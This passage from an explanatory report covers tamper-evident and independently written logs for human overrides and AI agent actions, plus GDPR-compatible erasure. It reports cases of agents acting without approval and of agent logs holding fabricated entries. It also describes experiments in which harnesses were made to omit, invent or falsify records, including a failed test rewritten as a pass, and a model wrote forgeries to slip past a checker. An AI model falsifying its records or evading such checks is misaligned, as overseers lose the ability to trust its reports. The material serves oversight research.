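The bank sends the root to the auditor as a checkpoint. To prove later that the override is in the log, the bank gives the reviewer *r*₃ and two hashes, *d* and *left*. The reviewer computes *c* from *r*₃, *right* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *left* and *right*. If the result matches the auditor's copy, the log contained the override, exactly as it now reads, at that checkpoint. This is called an **inclusion proof**. The reviewer receives only hashes derived from the other entries, not their text.

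The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For a million entries, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Bayer and colleagues used such trees for time-stamps in 1992 and suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper so that libraries would preserve it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted the trees to a growing log kept by an untrusted operator. In their test log of 80 million events, the complete proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

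A growing log gets a new root with each entry, so the auditor also needs to check that the new log still contains the old one. Suppose the bank sends one checkpoint at 14:05, when the log has two entries, and another at 15:00, when it has four. The first root equals *left*. For a **consistency proof**, the bank supplies *right*, and the auditor checks that H(*left* ‖ *right*) equals the second root. If it does, the first two entries have not changed, and the auditor has not had to read them. Larger logs need more hashes, but the number again grows only with the number of levels in the tree.

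Crosby and Wallach add a way to mark entries in the log, which suits override records well. The software can mark each override and every point in the tree with an override somewhere below it. When a reviewer asks for all the overrides, the operator returns the list with a proof that the unmarked branches contain none. A bank could also store the largest payment below each point and prove that it had left out no override above EUR 40,000. The bank has to choose these markings when it sets up the log. The proof covers only entries that are in the log and correctly marked, so an officer's release that the case system recorded as routine would not appear in the list.

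### Showing different logs to different readers

The operator can defeat all of these proofs by keeping two logs. Suppose the bank shows its regulator a log with the override and shows the customer's lawyer one without it. Each log has its own tree, valid signatures and a consistent series of checkpoints. Unless the regulator and the lawyer compare checkpoints, neither will find anything wrong.

The two logs have different roots. If the regulator and the lawyer hold signed checkpoints for the same number of entries but with different roots, those checkpoints are enough to show that the bank signed two incompatible histories. If the numbers of entries differ, the regulator and the lawyer can ask the bank for a consistency proof from one checkpoint to the other, which it cannot produce.

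Crosby and Wallach's design requires everyone who receives a checkpoint to pass it on to auditors immediately, and at least one auditor must be honest. Alternatively, the operator can publish its checkpoints where everyone sees the same ones. Both approaches depend on someone checking, because an operator that knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can change the entries behind it without risk.

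The best-known use of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates used to verify a website's identity. If a company issues a certificate for a bank's website to an impostor, the real bank can find out from the log. RFC 6962 (2013) and its successor, RFC 9162 (2021), specify the trees and both kinds of proof. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *Auditable logs?*, Nordberg traces the method to Crosby and Wallach's paper.

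An operator can also appoint independent **witnesses**. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only with a consistency proof connecting the two. It needs no access to the entries. If there are *n* witnesses and readers accept a checkpoint only with *k* signatures, any two accepted checkpoints have at least

2*k* − *n*

witnesses in common. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the overlap is three. To get two conflicting logs accepted, the bank would have to corrupt at least three witnesses. Five witnesses who all depend on the bank for their income would offer much less protection than the formula suggests.

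### Attacks and protections

The table shows which attacks each protection reveals. The checkpoint column assumes that an outside party received a checkpoint after the entry in question was written. The witness column also assumes that enough witnesses are honest.

| Attack | Hash chain alone | Signatures | Forward-secure keys | Outside checkpoint | Independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
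| Someone edits, deletes or moves a middle entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone without a key changes the last entry and its hash | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cuts off the end of the log | No | No | Once the log should have closed | Yes | Yes |
| Someone without a key rebuilds the chain | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder steals the current key and rewrites older entries | No | No | Yes, if the checker tests every tag | Yes | Yes |
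| The operator rewrites the log with keys it has kept | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The operator shows different logs to different readers | No | No | No | Only if the readers use the same checkpoint | Yes |
| The writer leaves an event out | No | No | No | No | No |
| The writer enters something false | No | No | No | No | No |

The last two attacks succeed because they happen before anything is hashed. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, since an action that bypasses it leaves nothing to hash. Only another record of the same events can expose the omission or the false entry.

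### An email missing from a valid log

Zhao illustrates the problem with the firm whose AI agent emailed a press address. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each of these emails needs a **grant**, a permission from the authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand.

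The hash chain and signatures in the agent's log all pass the check. The authorisation server and the mail gateway keep separate logs.

In one variant of the case, the gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but this does not prove that the agent committed a violation, because nobody knows whether the agent sent it. Zhao's verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, shows who sent the email.

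### Why no check of the log alone can settle the claim

Zhao turns the example into a general result. A **world** is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A **rule** takes some of those records and returns one of three verdicts: "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule is **sound** if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

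The central lemma is that if a claim is true in one world and false in another, and both worlds give a sound rule the same records as input, the rule must return "undecidable" in both. The same input produces the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

Janssen's criterion for inferring a legal fact from a record is based on the same reasoning. Zhao applies it to claims about many actions at once, where a single missing entry can change the conclusion.

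Suppose a bank claims that its officers acted within their authority in every release they made in March, and its log contains 40 releases, all authorised. If an officer without authority had made a 41st release that the case system never recorded, the log would still contain the same 40 entries, with the same hashes, signatures and auditor's checkpoints. A reviewer who has only this log therefore cannot establish that the claim is true, however strong the cryptography.

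Three conditions follow for any claim that every action complied with a policy.

The reviewer needs evidence that would reveal an unrecorded violation. If a violation could always occur without changing the independent records, no sound rule could ever conclude that none had occurred. A gateway's log can supply this evidence if every relevant action has to pass through the gateway. The reviewer looks up each of the agent's log entries in the gateway's log to check whether the recorded emails were sent, and looks up each gateway entry in the agent's log to check whether any are missing there.

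If a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, independent records have to show both the approval and the details approved. A record that someone approved "an email" does not show that they approved sending a particular attachment to a particular recipient.

**Completeness.** Signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints cannot justify a finding of "supported" if they cover only the entries that the audited party chose to submit, because an action left out of the log does not affect any of them. In a test that Zhao cites, a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

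These three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An agent that can reach the internet by a second route can appear to satisfy them all and still send emails that no gateway records.

Disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. The claim about all of March is false if one action certainly took place and a complete list of grants contains none for it, even if other logs have disappeared.

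### Why a logged confirmation is not an authorisation

The email to the press address, numbered tx-23, meets this test if the server's log is complete. The agent's log and the gateway both record the email with the same attachment hash, but the server has no grant for it. The only sign of approval is a chat-window confirmation by "user:alvarez" in the agent's log.

The firm cannot use the agent's log to prove that Alvarez approved this email, because the agent's own interface wrote the entry. The interface could have recorded the same confirmation if Alvarez had never clicked, or had clicked after the window had shown a different recipient. Neither the server nor the gateway recorded what happened in the window, so by the lemma the entry cannot distinguish these cases from a real approval. Signing the entry would not help, since the signature would come from the system whose reliability is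 in doubt.

A grant is better evidence because the authorisation server writes it, the agent cannot alter it, and it lists the recipient and the attachment. However, it does not show what Alvarez understood. The verdict shows only that nobody approved the email in the way the policy requires, so Alvarez may still have wanted it sent.

Zhao's policy allows one grant to cover several documents for one recipient, so people do not have to approve every email separately. That seems wise because people quickly tire of approval prompts, and the reviewer can still check each email against the grant.

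The payment case has a similar weak point. The authorisation system confirmed that the officer could release up to EUR 50,000, which covers the amount but not the account. If the bank's policy also required approval of each payee, the reviewer would need a record from the authorisation system naming account A-3306. The case system's record that the officer approved the account would not be enough if that system was under suspicion.

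### What the model assumes

The proofs hold in a simplified world with the following assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action but never records an action that it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. It cannot alter or forge their records.
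- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval really came from the account's owner.
- A record that counts as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

Some of these assumptions are generous. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so an audited party may well record actions that never took place. If the agent can also invent actions, the same records fit even more possible histories, and the claim becomes harder to support. The other verdict becomes weaker too, because the agent's own entry would no longer prove that the agent sent tx-23. The reviewer would need the gateway to identify the sender.

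The third assumption did not hold in Horizon, where Fujitsu's staff could insert entries that appeared to come from a branch. Someone with a stolen password can likewise make an authorisation server record entries that appear to come from the password's owner.

Independence is the most important assumption, and whether it holds depends on whom the reviewer suspects. In Zhao's example, the agent, the server and the gateway all belong to one firm. They count as independent when the question is whether one team's agent broke the firm's policy. But if the firm itself might want to hide something, it controls all three, and the reviewer needs an outside record, such as the recipient's copy of the email. Likewise, in the payment case, the bank's payment system is a good check on the duty officer, but a reviewer who suspects the bank should ask the receiving bank what arrived and the telephone company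 which calls took place.

The standard of proof is also stricter than the one auditors normally use, because a sound rule can never be wrong, whereas auditors accept some risk of error when they test samples. Zhao deliberately leaves sampling out. A sample check like the one in the Hugging Face investigation cannot show that a log is complete in Zhao's sense, but it can give good reason to think that few entries are missing. The sample still has to come from a record written by someone other than the audited party.

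### Overrides that leave no trace elsewhere

A second system's record is harder to find for some overrides than for others. When an officer lifts a hold, the payment system and the receiving bank both record the resulting payment. When an officer refuses a payment that the model had passed, no money moves, so if the case system fails to record the refusal, no gateway has an event that would reveal the omission.

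The bank can partly solve this by having the fraud model's software number every payment it scores and send the list to a separate system. Each number then needs a matching result, such as "sent", "held" or "refused by officer". A number with no result suggests an entry is missing, but doesn't show what the officer did.

It is even harder to ensure a record when a person stops an AI agent between two actions, because there may be no output waiting for a decision. If only the harness records presses of the stop button, a lost entry looks the same as no press. The simplest remedy is to have the button signal the harness and a separate log at the same time.

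## Tests of tamper-evident and independently written logs

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested tamper-evident and independently written logs of AI agents and computer systems, but not records of human overrides. All the papers are preprints that had not been peer reviewed, except for a conference paper on fast system logging.

### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

Dai, Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test, reported in *Hearsay*, a preprint from September 2026. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept such a record. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only an append-only log written by the framework itself.

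A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and gave the other one partial credit. Two people re-judged a sample of the audit's other verdicts, but no person checked these 16. The audit left out Claude Code because its source code is not public.

Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times. Failure was very unlikely because the harness computed each hash from the false record and nobody changed the record afterwards. The test showed the gap between integrity and completeness again, in working software.

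Some records were also incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted it for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. An investigator would see an orderly series of steps, with no sign that the model had first proposed something else. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

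### How well readers notice a changed record

The researchers tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record from its content. They had the five harnesses carry out 14 short programming tasks. A script then made one change to a copy of each of 115 records, removing, rewriting or inventing an item. The researchers kept repairing the script until a strong AI model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one more often than chance. The results therefore apply only to careful changes.

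Three AI models read the records one at a time and judged whether each had been altered. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three people reading each record and the majority deciding. The last column of the table is calculated from these results and assumes that one record in ten has been altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that would be correct |
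|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| Human panels | 37% | 10% | 29% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many records. If 100 records in 1,000 were altered, it would flag 85 of them along with 378 unaltered ones. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

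Omissions were particularly hard to notice. When the researchers asked the models outright whether each aider record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often (11 of 14) than those with a missing reply (8 of 14).

The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of cases when they had the record of the run, and in 17% or fewer when they had only the finished code. However, they overestimated how well their evidence supported their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own words. The share they marked was higher than the share a mechanical rule found, by 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 46 for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. A reviewer who uses an AI model to read a long log may therefore get a correct, well-argued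 answer that depends almost entirely on the account given by the party under review.

### Comparing the record with a second ledger

To remedy this, the researchers had their test environment keep a separate ledger that the harness could not write to. The environment recorded activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid. It logged every request to the model and every reply at the first, and every program that started and every file that changed at the second.

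A program then compared the two accounts. It treated material found only in the ledger as a possible omission and material found only in the record as a possible fabrication or rewrite. For each record format, the program needed a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the file into comparable pieces. It also needed a list of exemptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text that never passes through either point.

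| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| Records on which the researchers wrote the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with later additions |
| New runs of three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

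The held-out result of 109 of 115 is less impressive than it looks, because the program wrongly flagged almost a third of the clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, which the researchers had foreseen for one format but not for two others. Adding exemptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had read the records by then, so that figure is weak evidence of how the program would do on new ones.

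The third test is the strongest because the researchers committed every rule and exemption before the runs began. They used a different company's model, GPT-5.5, to drive the harnesses. The check for fabrications and rewrites raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, or somewhat more, since the runs repeated the same 14 tasks. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, the program flagged all 199 of them, so the rules were not too lenient to flag anything.

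Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write fabrications that would pass. The original check missed 35 of 100, so a check that works on ordinary records can have gaps that appear only when the forger knows the rules. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but the stricter version wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

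Another test shows why the ledger needs to record at both points. The researchers made a harness change a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record. The other part of the ledger had separately logged that the test program failed, and it revealed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. It raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

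### What the second ledger costs and misses

In the final tests, the ledger had to be 1.08 times as large as the records it checked. The researchers' own ledger took up 2.78 times as much space, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every copy. This storage costs little for text logs but might be expensive for an organisation that logs images or audio.

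The ledger also has gaps, since it records only what passes the two points and, for some program output, only whether the program succeeded. It is reliable only if whoever runs the test environment is honest, because an operator could rewrite the ledger to match a false record. The researchers therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This outside check would not have helped METR's team with the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was both the operator and the model's provider.

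The study was narrow, with one operator, five harnesses and tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. The most important limit for override records is that nobody approved, refused or stopped anything while the agents ran. In the three end-user products tested, the researchers had answered every confirmation prompt in advance.

### Why a keyed chain caught every change

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, preprint, September 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Fernandez protected ten-entry logs with a chain of keyed tags, or message authentication codes, and tried five attacks 100 times each: changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping two entries, replacing a tag with random data, and forging the first tag and copying it into the next entry. The check detected all 500 attacks.

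Both results are right because the tests involve different attackers. Fernandez's attacker arrived after the log was written and did not have the key. In the aider test, aider itself wrote false entries, and nobody altered the log later. If aider had used Fernandez's chain, it would have held the key and computed a valid tag for every false entry.

The figure of 500 is also less informative than it sounds, because guessing a valid tag by chance is practically impossible. Repeating the same five attacks therefore mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Fernandez did not test deletion of the newest entries, which a keyed chain cannot detect by itself.

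Bindschaedler and colleagues tested more kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 events, making each kind of change at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only changes to the last entry. Adding Merkle trees over batches of 100 events caught every edit and deletion. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle trees revealed a second, conflicting version of the log, but comparison with roots stored on a public blockchain detected it every time. These were single runs with a simulated agent, so they too test the design more than they estimate a detection rate.

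Of these papers, Fernandez's preprint also comes closest to testing override records. When an agent halts and cannot safely resume, his system assembles the evidence, and a named person adds a decision, its scope and a rationale. The person's digital signature covers both the evidence and these additions. The system therefore cannot forge a decision without the person's key, and the person cannot later claim to have seen different evidence. A bank could use the same method to stop its case system from creating a release in an officer's name, a protection that subpostmasters lacked in Horizon.

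The checking software rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse these signed records. No people took part in the experiment, so it could not show whether people would read the evidence or write a truthful rationale. A programmed policy made the decisions in a simulation with 3,812 halts, and under its default settings it chose "resume" in all 1,800 cases that needed a signature.

### Whether an intact log answers the question

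A log can pass every integrity check and still lack the facts that a reviewer needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint from June, tests how often people would be misled if they treated the existence of a log as proof that it was sufficient. It contains 64 artificial cases with different kinds of agent records, some deliberately degraded. The questions concern facts about a single decision, such as who acted, with what authority and under which policy.

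A method that accepted any case with an activity trace led to overclaiming in 75% of cases, and one that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. A third method, based on Solozobov's own earlier work, checked each required fact separately and never led to overclaiming, but its average accuracy was only 56%. A method that rejected every record would also avoid overclaiming. The correct answers came from the rules used to build the cases, not from human reviewers, so the percentages are weak evidence about real logs. The error is still realistic, since an auditor makes it by ticking a box marked "audit log present".

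### Speed, storage and lost entries

Tamper-evidence adds little delay to a single entry. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain log entry took a median of 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, and an entry with their full set of protections took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch and the software had to sign a blockchain transaction. A person releasing a payment would not notice either delay. At 512 bytes each, the 63,480 entries in the bank's log by August would fill about 33 megabytes.

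Storing the batch roots could cost far more than storing the log. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the researchers estimated that it would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Both estimates depend on assumed fees and exchange rates.

Heavy use is a bigger danger to a log than slow entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), another preprint, tested a ledger for a system in which separate components propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. The ledger was complete when the actions came one after another, but entries disappeared when several programs wrote to it at once.

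| Programs writing at once | Entries lost before the repair | Entries lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The repair added a lock so that only one program could write at a time. Each program also had to write its entry in one operation and confirm that the entry had reached the disk. With these changes, each write took about 4.5 times as long. Fernandez used a similar lock in a test where 16 simultaneous processes wrote 800 entries without losing any.

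Jing also found 12 half-written lines that the ledger-reading software skipped without a warning. A reviewer could have searched the ledger, found no override and concluded that none had happened. A bank can guard against this by counting unreadable lines and reporting them with every search.

Searching slowed down as the ledger grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest took 676. Reading the file backwards cut the first time to less than one millisecond, but the second only to 228. A reviewer can easily wait a quarter of a second, but the delay matters more when a system has to look up an old approval before it lets an action proceed.

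The peer-reviewed study, *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025), concerns much busier logs. It describes NITRO, which records the requests programs make to a computer's operating system. In the study's stress tests, NITRO lost almost no entries, while other logging systems lost between 31% and 98%. NITRO was also 10 to 25 times faster in those tests and 2 to 10 times faster on more realistic work.

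NITRO achieves this partly by giving each processor core its own key, so the cores can protect their entries without waiting for one another. It also adjusts the flow of entries to storage as the load changes. The comparison comes from NITRO's designers, who had an incentive to tune their own system well. Still, losses of 31% or more are too large to dismiss, so an organisation should test its log at its busiest hour.

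A bank's officers make too few overrides to overload a log by themselves. But if their overrides share a log with millions of automatic events, a burst of machine activity, such as a wave of fraudulent payments, could crowd out the human decisions when they matter most. Overrides should therefore have their own queue, and the case system should not complete a release until the log has confirmed the entry. Emergency stops should not wait for confirmation, because a full log must never prevent someone from stopping a machine.

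### Choosing a second writer for an override

The ledger in *Hearsay* worked because it was placed at a point the harness had to pass through. A log of human overrides should also be placed where the override has to pass through it, but the right place depends on the type of override.

| Human act | Possible second writer | What its record can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using authority to override | Identity server | The account, the time and the permissions in force | Who was at the keyboard, and what they understood |
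| Releasing a held payment | Payment system or receiving bank | The amount, the account and the time | Who released it, and why |
| Changing a stored value | The database's own log | The old and new values | Whether the change was justified |
| Stopping an AI agent | The model's provider, or a monitor of running programs | When activity ceased | Whether a person caused it |
| Stating a reason | A separate store that receives the text when the officer saves it | That the text existed by then | Whether it is true |

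The payment system is the best starting point for the payment case, because no money can leave the bank without it. Its records would confirm that EUR 48,000 went to account A-3306 at 14:06:15. They would not identify the duty officer, so the reviewer also needs the identity server's records.

An identity server is less useful if officers sign in once in the morning and stay signed in all day. Its log would show a login at, say, 08:55 but nothing for a release at 14:06. The bank could require officers to confirm each release through the identity server, perhaps only above EUR 10,000. This would create an independent record of each large release, but the experiments on effort suggest it would also discourage some releases, including good ones.

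The comparison should run in both directions. If the payment system sent 52 payments in March that the model had held, but the case system contains 51 releases, someone has to explain the extra payment. A release entry without a matching payment also needs an explanation. The entry could be false, or the customer's account might have been short of funds.

The bank should list such harmless explanations and test the list on earlier months before it looks at the month under review. The false alarms in *Hearsay* show how much this preparation matters.

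The second writer also needs different administrators. If one team can edit both the case system and the payment system's log, someone on that team can change the records to match.

None of these studies tested a second writer on human overrides, so nobody has measured how many missing or false override entries comparing the two logs would catch. An override is often a single click, which leaves far less to compare than an agent's long exchange with a model. Refusals and ignored warnings may leave nothing in the second system. The studies also did not test whether human reviewers reach better verdicts when they receive the results of the comparison. In *Hearsay*, giving AI readers the ledger barely changed how often they identified the fault, but the researchers did not ask them to use it to look for alterations.

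A second writer also creates more data to protect. If the separate store keeps the officer's full note, the bank holds two copies of a remark about the customer's hospital stay.

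## Removing personal and sensitive data without losing the evidence

Both copies of that remark fall under data-protection law, which limits what a bank may record about people and how long it may keep it. A tamper-evident log makes those limits harder to follow, because deleting the words "hospital stay" from the override entry breaks the hash chain. A reviewer who finds the mismatch cannot tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. The bank can delete the words without breaking the chain only if it plans for deletion before it writes the entry.

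### What the GDPR lets a bank keep

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, collect no more than is necessary for those purposes, and keep the data accurate. They may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Article 5 also requires them to protect data against loss and unauthorised changes, so it supports careful logging as well as limiting it.

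Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when the organisation no longer needs the data or has used them unlawfully. The organisation can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs them to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. Each exception covers only the data necessary for that purpose.

In the payment case, this means treating parts of the record differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, notes in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that EU money-laundering rules require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The amount, the account and the customer's identity clearly qualify, but a remark about a hospital stay probably does not.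 The bank could still keep the remark while it needs it for the dispute with the customer. After the dispute ends, the bank has much less reason to keep the remark, so it may need an earlier deletion date than the amount.

The remark also concerns health, and under Article 9 the bank needs a specific exception to record health data. An officer typing into a free-text box is unlikely to check whether one applies.

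The note may also be inaccurate. If the person on the phone was a fraudster, they may have invented the hospital stay. The note would then contain false information about the customer, even though it accurately records what the officer heard. Adding an entry that says "customer denies having been in hospital" would correct that information while preserving the record of the call. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one this way, even though the earlier one stays visible.

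### What the EDPB expects of unchangeable logs

The EDPB wrote its guidelines for blockchains, which usually have copies held by several parties. It adopted the final version on 7 July 2026, and Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports very few changes from the April 2025 draft. Part of the guidance does not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, which is closer to the bank's log. But the EDPB still expects such an organisation to consider whether it needs the chain, and suggests that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain that holds personal data.

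The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. An organisation that did not plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain to remove one person's data. Organisations also cannot assume that they may keep personal data for as long as the chain exists. The EDPB strongly discourages storing personal data as plain text on a chain. It prefers that the chain hold a short proof that the data existed, with the data kept elsewhere.

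The German industry association Bitkom (2025) argued in its comments on the draft guidelines that salting hashes, storing data outside the ledger and withdrawing decryption keys can reconcile unchangeable ledgers with data protection. The final guidelines discuss similar techniques but warn that each has weaknesses. They are also not entirely consistent, since one passage recommends a hash made with a secret key as a proof of existence, while a later one advises against putting "hashed data" on a chain at all. A cautious bank would therefore put as little as possible on the chain, even in hashed form.

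### Recording less

The bank does not have to delete data it never records. The reason code did not require the officer's second sentence, which explained why the payment was late. A line above the text box, such as "Do not include health or family details", might have kept that explanation out.

But if a missing detail turns out to matter, nobody can recover it. Here, the hospital story may have been how the caller won the officer's trust. The bank could have kept that evidence less intrusively by offering a tick-box such as "caller gave a personal reason for urgency or delay". A reviewer would then know that the caller had given such a reason, but not what it was.

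### Keeping the text outside the log

If the bank does need the text, it can keep it outside the log in the following way:

1. The case system generates a long random number, the **salt**, for the note.
2. It computes *c* = H(salt ‖ note) and writes *c* in the log entry instead of the note. This value is a **commitment**, which fixes the text without revealing it.
3. It stores the note and the salt in an ordinary database, where the bank can delete them.
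4. A reviewer who receives the note and the salt computes *c* again and compares it with the log.

To erase the note, the bank deletes the text and the salt, including any backups. The log entry still contains *c*, so every hash in the chain matches. The reviewer can confirm that the officer wrote something by 14:06 and that the other entries are unchanged, but can no longer check what the officer wrote.

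The salt prevents anyone from finding the data by guessing. Without it, a modern graphics card, which can easily compute a billion hashes a second, could test all 10 billion possible ten-digit account numbers in ten seconds. A reason code from the bank's list would take at most eight guesses. With a secret 128-bit salt, each guess would have to be tested with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, which would take around 10²² years at that rate.

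Each field needs its own salt. If the amount and the note shared one, a reviewer given the salt to check the amount could also use it to test guesses about the note. The salt also has to stay secret, because anyone who has it would again need only 10 billion guesses to find the original value.

A salted hash hides the text only as long as the hash function remains secure. The EDPB also discusses "perfectly hiding" commitments, which do not have this weakness. A well-known example is the Pedersen commitment:

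*C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ,

where *m* is the data written as a number, *r* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. For every possible *m* there is some *r* that gives the same *C*. Once the bank has destroyed *m* and *r*, even unlimited computing power could not recover the data, because *C* fits every possible note equally well.

This protection gives the reviewer a weaker guarantee, because someone who could solve a hard mathematical problem relating *g* and *h* could open the same commitment to a different note. No commitment can protect perfectly against both discovery and substitution, so the bank has to choose which protection depends on an assumption about computing power.

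Brömme adds that organisations have to settle the exact form of a record, including any redactions, before they compute its hash. "EUR 48,000" and "48000 EUR" mean the same thing but have different hashes. If the bank removes a name from a file after hashing it, the reviewer's copy will not match the recorded hash.

### Destroying the key to one record

The bank can instead encrypt each note with a separate key and keep the encrypted text in the log. To erase a note, it destroys that note's key. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including copies in backups and copies already sent to outsiders, which the bank might struggle to find.

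The keys must be independent of one another. If the software derives each key from a master key and the event identifier, destroying a derived key achieves nothing, because anyone with the master key can recompute it.

The EDPB warns that encrypted personal data remain personal data. If the key has already leaked, or someone later breaks the encryption, the text becomes readable again. A reviewer cannot prove that no copy of the key survives. A manager who wanted to hide a note could also destroy its 32-byte key and leave the log looking intact.

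### Recording the deletion

Each deletion needs its own log entry, so that a reviewer who asks for a deleted note can find out why it is missing. The entry should record the event and field affected, the kind of data removed, the legal ground, the time, who ordered the deletion and who carried it out.

Describing the removed material as "information about the customer's hospital treatment" would reveal much of what the bank had just erased. "Personal circumstances" is less informative but safer.

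A reviewer can also look for patterns in the deletion entries. Suppose the bank erased notes in 2% of overrides overall but in 30% of those that led to a confirmed fraud. The difference may arise because customers who have lost money complain more, but the reviewer should still ask who approved those deletions.

### Showing a reviewer only some fields

Often a reviewer needs part of a record and the bank has good reason to withhold the rest. If the log has a separate salted commitment for each field, the bank can hand over the values and salts for the amount, the time and the officer's authority, and only the commitments for the other fields. The reviewer can then check the disclosed fields against the log and see how many fields the bank withheld. SD-JWT, a format for digital credentials developed at the IETF, uses salted hashes in a similar way.

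This method, called **selective disclosure**, lets the reviewer verify that the disclosed fields match those in the log. However, the bank chooses which fields to withhold, and the method cannot show that they are irrelevant. The reviewer should therefore name the required fields in advance.

| Technique | What stays in the log | What a reviewer can still check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
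| Recording less | Only the fields the bank chose | Every recorded field | Nobody can recover an unrecorded detail |
| Text outside, commitment inside | The commitment | That a text existed, and that other fields are unchanged | Someone may have kept the text and salt |
| Destroying a key | The encrypted text | The same, and often the text's approximate length | A surviving key makes the text readable |
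| Recorded deletion | An entry about the deletion | Who deleted what kind of data, when and on what ground | The explanation may be false |
| Selective disclosure | A commitment for every field | That the disclosed fields match the log | The holder chooses what to withhold |

### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

After the bank deletes the note, the commitment stays in the log. If the commitment still counts as personal data, the customer can argue that the bank has not finished erasing their data.

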